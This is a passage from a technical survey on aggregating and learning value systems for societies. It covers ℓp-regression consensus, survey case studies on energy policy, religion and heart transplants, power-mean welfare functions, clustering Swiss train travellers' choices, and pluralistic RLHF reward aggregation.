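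Influence matters less as p increases. If Carla counted three times as much as each of the others, the consensus would drop from 0.8 to 0.1 at p = 1 and from 0.567 to 0.38 at p = 2. At p = ∞ it would stay at 0.45, because the formula then doesn't depend on influence.

Lera-Leri and colleagues show that this is a standard problem called *ℓp-regression*, which has known solution methods. For p = 2, the answer is the weighted average of the agents' numbers. For p = 1 and p = ∞, a linear program finds it. Other values of p require *iteratively reweighted least squares*, which repeatedly takes a weighted average and gives more weight to agents who were far from the previous one. A simple version can fail. For the travellers at p = 3, it starts at the mean of 0.567 and then alternates forever between 0.45 and 0.567, although the right answer is 0.510. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore use a variant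 that is proven to converge for every p.

### Which consensus is utilitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 the utilitarian case and p = ∞ the egalitarian case. They take these terms and the distance functions from González-Pachón and Romero, and explain that the consensus at p = 1 maximises total welfare.

That is correct if an agent's welfare is the closeness of the consensus weights to the agent's own. It is wrong if welfare means how highly the agent scores the option that society chooses. Let E and S be an option's alignments with efficiency and sustainability, and let wᵢ be agent i's weight on efficiency. The sum of the agents' scores is

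sum over i of (wᵢE + (1 − wᵢ)S) = n × (w̄E + (1 − w̄)S),

where w̄ is the average weight. The option with the highest total score is therefore always the one that the average weights select, and averaging is the p = 2 case. For the travellers, the "utilitarian" consensus of 0.8 selects e1, which has a total score of −5.66, when e2 has −5.13. Anyone who wants to maximise the sum of people's scores should use p = 2.

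The choice of meaning has practical consequences, because a city council that selected "utilitarian" from a menu would get the median. Most people presumably care more about which road they travel on than about how far their weights are from the consensus, which favours the score-based meaning. But if everyone prefers a consensus closer to their own weight, the median beats any other weight in a majority vote. It is also hard to manipulate, as the earlier example of the safety weights showed. Its drawback is that minorities have little influence. Abia Alonso and colleagues describe that influence at p = 1 as negligible, and in this example it is zero, since the consensus would stay at 0.8 whatever weight Carla put on efficiency.

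### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on two sets of survey data. In 2020, residents of Súdwest-Fryslân in the Netherlands took part in a Participatory Value Evaluation, a type of consultation in which people weigh policy options. Each participant distributed 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices in writing. Five values came up most often in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

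A method by Siebert and colleagues turned the points and explanations into individual value systems. For each value, it adds up the points a participant gave to the policies to which the value is relevant. Suppose a participant gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four policies. Cost-effectiveness gets 100 if it is relevant to all four, and nature gets 90 if it is relevant to all but the third. The method ranks the values by their totals and uses the written explanations to help break ties.

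The researchers then combined the rankings of 795 participants. The numbers below are positions in the consensus ranking, so lower is better.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

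The egalitarian consensus ranks all five values equally, which is fair to everyone in a sense but doesn't help a policymaker. The p = 2 row averages people's ranking positions, so it is a Borda count apart from its treatment of ties. It also treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from fourth to fifth, although rankings provide no evidence that these steps are equal.

The results for the tables of values and policies are more worrying. Each participant's table contains only ones and zeros, where a one means the value is relevant to the policy. No entry was a one for more than half the participants, so at p = 1 the consensus table is all zeros. At p = ∞ every entry is 0.5, because each was a one for at least one participant and a zero for at least one other. So the two settings with the clearest ethical labels give all six policies the same score, however the society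 ranks its values, and neither can be used to choose between them.

At p = 2 each entry is informative, because it is the share of participants whose own entry is one. For example, 45.2 per cent considered leadership relevant to the policy under which the municipality takes the lead. Ranking the six policies by the sum of their entries, with every value weighted equally, gives almost the same order as ranking them by the average points they received. The only difference is that the policies of letting the market decide and investing in energy storage swap places. This is a modest check, since the tables came partly from those same points.

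### Religion and permissiveness in 34 countries

The second data set, the European Values Study, is a large survey of attitudes across Europe. Here the agents are 34 countries and the two values are religiosity and permissiveness. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured a country's preference for religiosity by the share of its citizens who consider religion important, which was 0.36 in Germany and 0.94 in Georgia.

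| p | Consensus weight on religiosity, equal influence | Influence proportional to population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When the agents have equal influence, religiosity ranks above permissiveness at every p. When influence depends on population, permissiveness ranks higher at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity ranks higher at p = 3. On a scale from −1 to 1, the permissiveness score for parenthood by same-sex couples also changes, from 0.187 at p = 1 with population-based influence to −0.077 at p = ∞.

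The egalitarian figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. The other 32 countries could move anywhere between those two values without changing it. Fairness to the worst-off may require this, but it makes the consensus depend on the accuracy of two extreme measurements.

The average has a practical advantage. With population-based influence, p = 2 gives roughly the share of all citizens who consider religion important, regardless of country. With the other settings, the result also depends on how the citizens were grouped before aggregating.

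### How should a decision-maker choose p?

Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend calculating the consensus for many values of p and finding the p at which it becomes closer to the egalitarian result than to the utilitarian one. This happened at about p = 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. They also recommend comparing average and maximum disagreement. In the Dutch rankings, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest disagreement from 3 positions to 2 and raised the average by up to 8 per cent. A decision-maker can use such figures to see the trade-off at a given p, but still has to judge which trade-off to accept.

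As rules of thumb, Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest p = 1 for a participatory budget with high and representative turnout, p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps, and an intermediate p to correct for low turnout among poorer residents. The last suggestion seems mistaken, because raising p moves the consensus towards unusual value systems, whoever holds them. A few millionaires with unusual values would benefit as much as under-represented tenants. Increasing the tenants' influence cᵢ would correct for their low turnout directly.

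They also point out that consensus about values doesn't guarantee consensus about decisions. Suppose the travellers make 100 trips together, each with two routes. On 10 trips, the better route switches once the efficiency weight passes a point between 0.1 and 0.45. On the other 90, that point lies between 0.45 and 0.8. The egalitarian weight of 0.45 is equally far from everyone's, but it selects the route Carla opposes on 10 trips and the route Ana and Ben oppose on 90.

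Abia Alonso and colleagues therefore propose *minimal decision divergence*, which measures the distance between two value systems by how much the resulting decisions differ. An egalitarian rule based on this distance would overrule each traveller on 50 trips. With only two values, the change doesn't affect the median, which depends only on the order of the weights. The drawback is that somebody must specify the decisions in advance, as with the normalisation methods discussed earlier. Abia Alonso and colleagues had not yet built such a method when they proposed it.

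### Letting agents refuse

All these rules impose a result on every agent, but *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* describes a method that lets agents refuse one. Each agent states its value system and how far an agreement may differ from it. The program links agents whose value systems are close enough. In each round, every agent averages its current proposal with its neighbours' proposals and moves the result slightly towards its own value system. If a proposal exceeds an agent's limit, the link breaks. Over time the network splits into groups, each with its own agreement, and no central computer needs to hold everyone's data.

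If the travellers' limits are narrow, Ana and Ben agree on 0.8 and Carla keeps 0.1. If the limits are wide enough for one agreement, the result depends on how the method measures an agent's loss:

loss of agent i = sum over values j of ((ωⱼ − ωᵢⱼ) / (1 − ωᵢⱼ))²,

where ωⱼ is the proposed weight on value j and ωᵢⱼ is the agent's own. The denominator makes agents more sensitive about values they already weight heavily. Minimising the total loss gives an efficiency weight of about 0.34, much closer to Carla's 0.1 than to the 0.8 that two of the three travellers hold. Carla's 0.9 on sustainability is slightly more extreme than the others' 0.8 on efficiency, and squaring the small denominators turns this into almost four times the influence of Ana or Ben. The formula also gives agents a reason to overstate their main value.

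The paper applies the method to the same Dutch and European data and reports substantially higher individual utilities than existing alternatives. Utility here means closeness to an agent's own value system, so a method that may produce several agreements has a large advantage. Letting every agent keep its own value system would maximize utility. The result supports describing these populations by several value systems, but it doesn't help a society that must make one decision.

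### Heart transplants and weights of unit length

Heart allocation is such a decision, since a country needs one policy for all its patients. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) learned weights from 26 respondents recruited through academic communities. The respondents compared pairs of hypothetical outcomes for the whole US system, each described by six measures, such as life years gained per donor heart and the share of waiting patients who survive a year. After about 40 questions per person, the weights correctly predicted 80 per cent of the choices between further pairs in which the person had a clear preference.

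Zilberstein and colleagues rescaled each respondent's weights to unit length by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares, then averaged the weights across respondents. The rescaling leaves each person's own ranking unchanged, but it can change the result of averaging.

Suppose one driver cares only about efficiency, with weights (1, 0), and another cares equally about efficiency and sustainability, with weights (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.75, 0.25). Its efficiency weight is above the threshold of 0.727, so e1 wins. Scaling both drivers' weights to unit length before averaging changes the second driver's to (0.707, 0.707). The average is then (0.854, 0.354), or about (0.707, 0.293) after rescaling to sum to one. The efficiency weight is now below the threshold, so e2 wins.

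Scaling each person's weights to unit length gives more influence to people who spread their concern across many values. With six measures, the weights of someone who cares about all of them equally add up to √6, or about 2.45, while the weights of someone who cares about only one add up to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues don't argue that balanced people deserve more say, though one could. Some of their algorithms work with unit-length weights, and averaging is useful because if each person's weights are accurate to within some margin, so is the average. They describe averaging as maximising welfare, but acknowledge that it requires a common normalisation and that weights summing to one would work as well. This is the earlier problem of units again, because averaging maximises a different "welfare" under each normalisation.

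The average weight was 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the rate of transplants, 0.10 for patients who are biologically hard to match, 0.09 for patients from disadvantaged communities and 0.04 for transport distance. The standard deviation for hard-to-match patients was 0.16, larger than the average. Some respondents must have cared about these patients a great deal and many hardly at all, but the average doesn't show this.

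The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and tested it in a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the utility of an ideal policy that knew the future, compared with 66 per cent for the existing US policy. The share of disadvantaged patients who received a heart rose from 58.8 to 66.2 per cent, while the average distance a heart travelled grew from 610 to 731 miles. These figures are good evidence that a program can optimise a given aggregate, but they don't test the choice of aggregate, because the researchers judged the policy by the same utility function they had trained it to maximise.

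### Learning the rule from examples

In all these studies, the researchers chose the rule. To learn one instead, a program needs a family of candidate rules and some data that can distinguish between them. The *weighted power mean* is a convenient family. If agent i has utility uᵢ > 0 from an option, the option's social welfare is

M(u) = (a₁u₁^q + … + aₙuₙ^q)^(1/q),

where the aᵢ are non-negative weights on people that sum to one. At q = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average, which ranks options as a weighted sum does. As q approaches 0, it becomes the weighted geometric mean, which ranks options as the Nash product does if people have equal weights. As q falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a closely related family, with 1 − q as a measure of aversion to inequality.

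The parameter q applies to the benefits people get from an option, whereas the p of Lera-Leri and colleagues applies to distances between value systems. The utilities must also be on a common scale with a meaningful zero, for the reasons given earlier.

Consider one option that gives three people utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another that gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights on people, the welfare of each option is:

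| q | (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.545 | 0.565 |
| −1 | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The sum favours the first option, while the Nash product and the minimum favour the second.

Two kinds of data could reveal a planner's q. One is a welfare rating for each option. With equal weights, a single exact rating is enough unless everyone has the same utility for that option, because the power mean otherwise increases with q. For example, if the planner rates the first option at 0.545, q must be 0.

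Alternatively, the planner might only say which option is better. If the planner chooses the second option over the first, q must be below about 0.145. If the third person's utility in the first option is then raised from 0.2 to 0.4 and the planner switches to the first option, q must be above about −2.7. Further comparisons can narrow this range, and a program can choose each pair of options so that the answer splits the remaining range. Real planners are inconsistent, so the program would need many comparisons and a model of the planner's errors, such as Bradley-Terry.

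The weights on people are harder to learn. A planner who adds up utilities, but gives the third person more than half the total weight, also prefers (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.2), so this choice alone doesn't show whether a planner favours the third person or dislikes inequality. A second comparison, with someone else worst off, can distinguish the two. Offered (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) or (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), a planner who dislikes inequality still chooses the more equal option, while one who favours the third person chooses (0.2, 0.9, 0.9). A program needs enough variation of this kind for every person whose weight it has to learn. For a city, this means learning weights for a few large groups at most, or assuming that everyone counts equally.

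If q is learned, the society may not end up with a fixed set of value weights. At q = 1, the aggregate is again a weighted sum of efficiency, sustainability and the other values. At any other q, the society still has a ranking of options but generally no fixed weights, because how much efficiency it will give up for sustainability depends on how well each agent is already doing. The proposal to learn one weight per agent, described earlier, amounts to fixing q at 1 and learning only the aᵢ. This keeps the simple form but assumes that the sum is the right rule, even though the Nash product and the minimum can rank the options differently.

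### Where could the examples come from?

Past collective decisions, such as budgets and zoning plans, are plentiful, and the people who made them had to live with the results. But these decisions also reflect bargaining, legal limits and the options available at the time, so they are weak evidence of anyone's view of social welfare.

Experts or members of the public could judge hypothetical cases instead. Studies of organ allocation often ask which of two patients should get an organ, but Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends. Respondents know what they want the system to achieve, but they can't easily work out how a rule about individual patients affects thousands of transplants. The same objection applies to learning a welfare function, so respondents should compare what each group ends up with, and a program should work out which policy produces the outcome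 they prefer.

Moore and colleagues ran roughly this experiment, asking online participants to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal brought different benefits to three groups of equal size, such as shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. Participants chose the "best compromise", and in some conditions they had charts to help them. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a visit by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the others, while another cut it by 51 dollars for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger Nash product (132,651 against 10,201).

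When the two rules gave different outcomes, participants strongly preferred the Nash product's outcome. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred maximising the sum to maximising the minimum. Together, these findings suggest that a q fitted to ordinary people's judgements would lie somewhere between the sum and the minimum.

The phrase "best compromise" may suggest a solution that every group could accept, and participants might answer differently if asked which proposal does the most good. A utilitarian could also make the same choices. Suppose the real benefit of a saving grows with its square root, so the first 50 dollars help more than the next 50. The total benefit is then about 21.1 for the unequal proposal and 21.4 for the equal one, so a utilitarian would choose the equal one. In general, the Nash product of some quantities gives the same ranking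 as the sum of their logarithms, as Moore and colleagues note. The experiment used several types of benefit, and diminishing returns seem less likely for years of life than for money, but a program trained on such answers would still learn a mixture of views about fairness and views about how much people benefit.

The experiment also shows that most decisions give little evidence about which rule produced them. When each benefit could be 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the Nash product led to different decisions in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. With random benefits between 1 and 101, they did so in about 17 per cent. A program that learns from a society's past decisions may therefore need many of them to find a few informative cases, which is another reason to design the comparisons. In most of these scenarios, however, choosing the wrong one of the two rules would have done no harm.

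Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, including GPT-4, and found important differences from the human answers. Those models are now old, so anyone who wanted to use a current one as a cheaper substitute for human judgements would have to repeat the comparison.

### Would a learned rule repeat old injustices?

A program that learns from past decisions looks for the rule that best reproduces them. If those decisions neglected some people, the best-fitting rule will usually neglect them too. Suppose a council had to choose between two projects for two districts of equal size. The first gave the north a utility of 0.5 and the south 0.2, and the second gave them 0.4 and 0.6. The council chose the first. If it was maximising a weighted sum, it must have given the north more than four times as much weight as the south. A program that applied this rule to new projects would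 continue the neglect, and its mathematical method would give the choices more authority.

The transplant study contains a milder example. A program trained to imitate the existing US allocation policy would reach only 66 per cent of the best achievable utility, measured by the respondents' weights.

One reply is to fix some features of the rule in advance. If the designers require equal weights for both districts, no value of q can reproduce the council's choice, so the program must treat it as a mistake. But bias can also enter through q. If the council had chosen (0.9, 0.1) over (0.5, 0.6), the program could reproduce this with equal weights and a q of about 1.3 or more, which favors unequal outcomes. Limiting q to 1 or less prevents that. Neither restriction helps if the utilities are wrong. If a survey misses the poorest residents of the south, the data will understate what the district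 loses, and a rule with equal weights will still neglect them.

The fitted rule can also be useful even if nobody applies it. A council that has never stated its priorities is hard to challenge, but an estimate that it counted northern residents four times as heavily as those in the south gives southern residents something specific to dispute. The estimate needs careful interpretation, because a hidden constraint, such as land unsuitable for the second project, could produce the same figure.

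A third possibility is to collect new judgements and hide who the groups are. Moore and colleagues called their groups "apple", "bee" and "cow", which gave participants no reason to favour or penalise any of them. But this also prevents participants from considering how a group was treated before. Someone who thinks the south deserves extra weight because of decades of neglect can't express that view without knowing which group is the south.

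New judgements are probably a better basis for a rule that a society intends to use, while past decisions are more useful for criticism. But people will also disagree about the rule. If one respondent's answers fit q = 1 and another's fit q = −2, the program has to combine them, which repeats the original aggregation problem with rules instead of values. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to let each individual choose their own ethical principle, and expect that this might require new aggregation functions. Since q is a single number, the median is an obvious choice, and it would win a majority vote if everyone preferred a q closer to their own. Someone would still have to decide to use majority voting before any learning began.

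## How has a society's value system been learned from one-off choices?

Lera-Leri and colleagues start with a complete value system for each person and combine them with a formula. In the 2025 paper on societies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a program instead pools everyone's choices between pairs of options and looks for a small number of value systems that reproduce them. They tested it on a survey in which Swiss train travellers, the agents in this experiment, answered questions about trips.

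### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

The program learns from two kinds of comparison. In one, an agent says which of two options does better on a single value, such as efficiency. In the other, the agent says which option they prefer overall. The agent can choose either option or a tie, but doesn't say how strong the preference is. The program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its own scores for the options into a probability. Its prediction counts as correct if the more probable option is the one the agent chose, whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

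*Coherence* measures how well the learned grounding matches the comparisons on single values. For one value and n agents, it is

coherence = 1 − (1/n) × sum over agents j of (share of j's comparisons on this value that the grounding gets wrong).

If the grounding reproduces all of Ana's and Ben's comparisons on efficiency but only three of Carla's four, its coherence for efficiency is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average of its coherence for each value.

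*Representativeness* applies to the overall choices. If β(j) is the value system that the program assigns to agent j, and d(l, j) is the share of j's choices that value system l gets wrong, then

representativeness = 1 − (1/n) × sum over j of d(β(j), j).

*Conciseness* is the smallest disagreement between any two of the learned value systems. The disagreement between two systems is the share of each agent's pairs that they order differently, averaged over the agents. High conciseness means that no two systems are near duplicates.

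Suppose the three travellers compare the same four pairs of routes, and Ben misreads the last question:

| Pair | First route's lead in efficiency | First route's lead in sustainability | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | −0.8 | first | first | second |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | first | first | second |
| 3 | +1 | −0.25 | first | first | second |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | first | second | first |

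Ana's weights of (0.8, 0.2) favour the first route every time. Used as a single value system for all three travellers, they match all four of Ana's answers, three of Ben's and one of Carla's, so representativeness is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.67. No other single set of weights gives a higher score. Giving Carla her own value system, with weights (0.1, 0.9), raises representativeness to 0.92. The two value systems disagree on three of the four pairs, so conciseness is 0.75. A third value system for Ben would not raise representativeness, because no weights can account for his slip, and giving him a copy of Ana's would reduce conciseness to zero.

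### Why coherence comes first

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine the last two measures into one score, adapted from the Dunn index in cluster analysis:

score = conciseness / (1 − representativeness).

For the two value systems in the example, the score is 0.75 / 0.083, or 9. The program searches for the highest score, but only among groundings with the highest achievable coherence, so the problem has two levels. The inner level determines what the values mean, and the outer level determines the number of value systems, their weights and which agents belong to each.

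Solving the inner level before the outer one can fail. Suppose route x is the most efficient, followed by z and then y, and the order for sustainability is the reverse. A traveller prefers x to y and y to z. One coherent grounding gives x the alignments (1, 0) with efficiency and sustainability, y (0, 1) and z (0.3, 0.3). With weights of (0.6, 0.4), x scores 0.6, y 0.4 and z 0.3, which matches the traveller's order. Another grounding changes z to (0.3, 0.7). It is just as coherent, since it still orders the routes correctly on both values, but no weights can reproduce the traveller's order, because ranking x above y requires more weight on efficiency than on sustainability and ranking y above z requires the opposite.

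The comparisons on single values therefore determine only how the options rank on each value. The program sets the distances between options to fit the overall choices, so a large gap in learned comfort needn't mean that anyone found one train much more comfortable than the other.

### How the program searches

The core of the algorithm comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, who used it to group people by their preferences between a language model's responses. It alternates between sorting the agents and refitting the groups:

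1. The program assigns each agent to the value system that best reproduces that agent's choices.
2. It adjusts the weights of every group, and the neural networks that represent the shared grounding, to reduce a total loss.
3. It checks the coherence of each value and changes the penalty for incoherence.
4. It returns to step 1.

The total loss is

choice loss − separation + sum over values i of λᵢ × (grounding loss for value i).

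The choice loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the agents' overall choices. The program minimises this instead of the number of wrong predictions because it changes smoothly with the weights. The separation term measures how different the predictions of the two most similar groups are, so subtracting it pushes them apart. The λᵢ are *Lagrange multipliers*, which set the price of violating a constraint. (The paper prints a minus sign before them, presumably by mistake, since that would reward incoherence.)

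Each multiplier starts at 0.01, so a grounding loss of 0.2 adds only 0.002 to the total, too little to have much effect on training. While a value's coherence is below its best level so far, its multiplier keeps growing, until distorting the value raises the total by more than the better choice predictions lower it. Once coherence is back at its best level, the multiplier slowly shrinks.

This procedure can get stuck if two quite different types of traveller start in the same group, because the program may fit a compromise that suits both well enough that neither moves to another group. An outer loop therefore keeps several candidate solutions, five in the main experiment, and repeatedly picks one to improve, favouring those with better scores. Sometimes it first mutates the candidate by dissolving a group, or creating one from randomly chosen agents, and adding noise to the weights and networks.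 New solutions replace those they beat on coherence, representativeness, conciseness and number of groups.

### The Swiss train travellers

The data cover 388 people who each made nine choices between two train connections, 3,492 choices in all. R Documentation's *apollo_swissRouteChoiceData* describes the source as a stated choice survey, so the choices were hypothetical. Each connection had a travel time, a price, a number of changes and a headway, which is the interval between trains.

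Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The travellers never compared connections on these values, so the researchers constructed the comparisons themselves. They treated a faster connection as better on time, a cheaper one as better on cost, and one with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. If a connection was better on only one of the two comfort features, they left the comparison to the program.

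A single value system reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices on average, two reproduced 81.5 per cent and three 84.5 per cent. These are averages over ten runs, as are the results for three groups:

| Group | Travellers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices reproduced | Trip purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 86.5% | 6% business, against 9% overall |
| Time | 88 | (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 79.7% | 23% business |
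| Cost | 38 | (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 81.6% | 16% shopping, against 8% overall |

The program was not given the trip purposes, so the link with business travel is some evidence that the groups are real. About 20 of the roughly 36 business travellers were in the time group. The link with shopping is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because 16 per cent of 38 people is about six. About 24 of the roughly 32 shoppers were in the comfort group. People in the cost group also had lower incomes on average and were less likely to have a car available.

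The conciseness of the three value systems was 0.429, which means that even the two most similar ones disagreed on about 43 per cent of pairs. The paper's text gives 46.1 per cent, but only the 0.429 in its results table fits the reported score of 2.77.

That score was higher with two groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because the second group hardly improved representativeness. This is a sensible judgement, but the formal objective didn't determine the number of groups. It also can't determine whether a society needs more than one value system, because conciseness has no meaning when there is only one. The search didn't determine the number of groups either, since it always used as many as the researchers allowed.

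It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. The program measures representativeness on the same choices it learns from, and gives each traveller whichever value system best fits that traveller's nine answers. Picking the best fit raises the score even when the answers follow no pattern. If someone answered by tossing a coin, one value system would match half the answers on average, but the best of three unrelated ones would match about 64 per cent. The observed gain from one value system to three was 3.8 percentage points, or about one extra choice for every three travellers. A test on choices held back from training would show how much of that gain remains.

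Further runs show how much the results depend on the constraints:

| Method | Value systems | Choices reproduced | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding first, then weights | 1 | 75.0% | 1 |
| Grounding and weights together | 1 | 80.7% | 1 |
| Grounding and weights together | 3 | 84.5% | 1 |
| Together, with the multipliers fixed at 0.01 | 1 | 89.5% | 0.64 for time, 0.90 for cost, 0.95 for comfort |
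| One neural network with no named values | 1 | 96.4% | About 0.5 or lower |

A single unrestricted score for the whole society matched more choices than three value systems did, but this doesn't show that the travellers agreed with each other. No two of them compared the same pair of trips, so their answers couldn't directly contradict each other, and a flexible network could memorise them. The program infers that travellers differ because one set of weights doesn't fit everyone, and how badly it fits depends on how strictly the researchers define the values.

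### Did the society care only about comfort?

When the program learned a single value system, the weights were 0 for time, 0 for cost and 0.99 for comfort. Taken literally, these weights mean that Swiss travellers didn't care how long a journey took or what it cost. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the result came from the comparisons they had left open, 28 per cent of the total, where the program could rate whichever train people tended to choose as the more comfortable one. The grounding networks also received travel times and prices as inputs, so the learned "comfort" could include a preference for fast or cheap trains.

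This can't be the whole explanation. If time and cost had no influence on the score, a program that got every open case right would still have had to match about 73 per cent of the others to reach 80.7 per cent overall. The travellers must often have chosen the train with fewer changes and a shorter headway.

The weights are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the alignments, which coherence doesn't determine. If the program made every time alignment 100 times larger, a weight of 0.001 would have the same effect as a weight of 0.1 on the original alignments. A weight that rounds to zero is therefore weak evidence that a value doesn't matter.

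A conventional statistical model of the same survey gives a different result. Apollo's *LC no covariates output* (2025), produced with a software package for analysing choices, divides the 388 people into two classes of about equal size. It estimates separate effects for travel time, price, headway and changes, all statistically significant in both classes. The first class would pay about 16 francs to save an hour and the second about 44, so neither comes close to ignoring time or money. The model assumes linear effects, as the value system weights do, but it has no comfort score that could absorb the influence of other features.

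Apollo's *LC with covariates output* (2025) tests whether commuting or having a car available predicts a traveller's class. People with a car were somewhat less likely to be in the class that is more careful with money. This fits the cost group above, but the effect falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Commuting made no clear difference. The model didn't include business or shopping trips, so it doesn't test the more striking links.

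### Learning without a cardinal scale

Adding up agents' individual value systems requires a cardinal function for each agent and a way to compare their units. This program needs neither, because it never gives an agent a separate function. Ana's answers enter the calculation only as choices, so there is no function of hers to rescale by 10 or 0.1. Representativeness averages the share of each agent's choices that are predicted correctly, so every agent has equal influence.

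If there is one group and every agent compares every pair of options, maximising representativeness means finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the agents' comparisons. This is Kemeny's rule, restricted to rankings that a weighted sum can produce. Like any rule based on rankings, the program doesn't account for how much more Carla may have at stake than Ana or Ben.

Restricting the result to a weighted sum of known features can also make an aggregation rule violate unanimous preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows this for Kemeny's rule, which normally respects them. The paper also proves that fitting such a sum with the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can override both a unanimous preference and a consistent set of majority preferences.

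A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 of 100 travellers put weights of (0.8, 0.2) on efficiency and sustainability, and the other 40 put (0.2, 0.8). They all compare three pairs of routes:

| Pair | First route's lead (efficiency, sustainability) | Travellers who prefer the first route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 60 |
| 2 | (1, −3) | 60 |
| 3 | (−0.02, 0.1) | 100 |

An efficiency weight of 0.8 agrees with the majority on every pair. But a program that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, with non-negative weights of any total size, arrives at about (0.16, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling and is more extreme than any traveller's weights. To keep the loss low on the first two pairs, the program has to predict a probability near 0.6 for each, so the first route should lead by about the same amount in both. Any weight on sustainability increases the difference between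 those two leads. The routes in the third pair are so close that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, and the program ranks the second route higher even though all 100 travellers prefer the first.

The Swiss program trains on this type of loss, but it can also change the distances between alignments, which may prevent some of these errors. The earlier result that pooled fitting follows the Borda count does not rule them out because, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it holds only with unlimited comparisons and a score that can take any form.

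Ge and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both failures. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some set of weights could put there and picks the one with the most head-to-head majority wins. It never ranks an option above one that everyone prefers to it. A computer can apply the rule efficiently, but only with data on which option the majority prefers in each pair. The Swiss survey lacks this data because only one person judged each pair, so the researchers would first have to estimate every traveller's full ranking from nine choices. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what must be given up to impose the two conditions.

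### Does one value system misrepresent a diverse society?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect people in the same social group to have similar value systems because they share a culture, and people in different groups to have different ones. If so, describing a society by a single value system hides differences that a planner might need to know about.

Chakraborty and colleagues make a mathematical case against pooling. They consider a population of groups whose members compare a language model's responses, and a program that fits one reward to all the comparisons. The program can only learn the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. If η is a group's share of the population, they prove that the distance between the learned reward parameters and the group's own is at least

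ε(1 − η) / (4D).

ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of the other groups, and D limits the size of the features that describe a response. With ε = 0.4 and D = 1, the minimum distance is 0.05 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.09 for one that makes up a tenth. A second theorem uses this distance to derive a minimum loss of reward for the group, which the paper calls an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward.

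Their experiments support the warning about minorities. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two. With equal numbers, the model predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72 per cent of the first group's choices but only 42 per cent of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

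The theorem compares each group's outcome with the best outcome for that group alone. Any shared decision, such as the travellers' choice of route, can fall short of this standard, even if a program learns each value system separately. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that learning several rewards doesn't by itself produce the single model they want, so they train it to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

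In one test, 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. The single-reward model produced positive reviews and ignored length, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This improvement was easy to achieve because the two wishes are compatible.

The rule also brings back the problem of comparing reward levels between people, because adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices but can change which group appears worst off. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) shows that, after learning each party's reward, a program can maximise the average, the minimum or the Nash product with the same statistical efficiency. Choosing among the three is then a decision about fairness that better learning doesn't settle.

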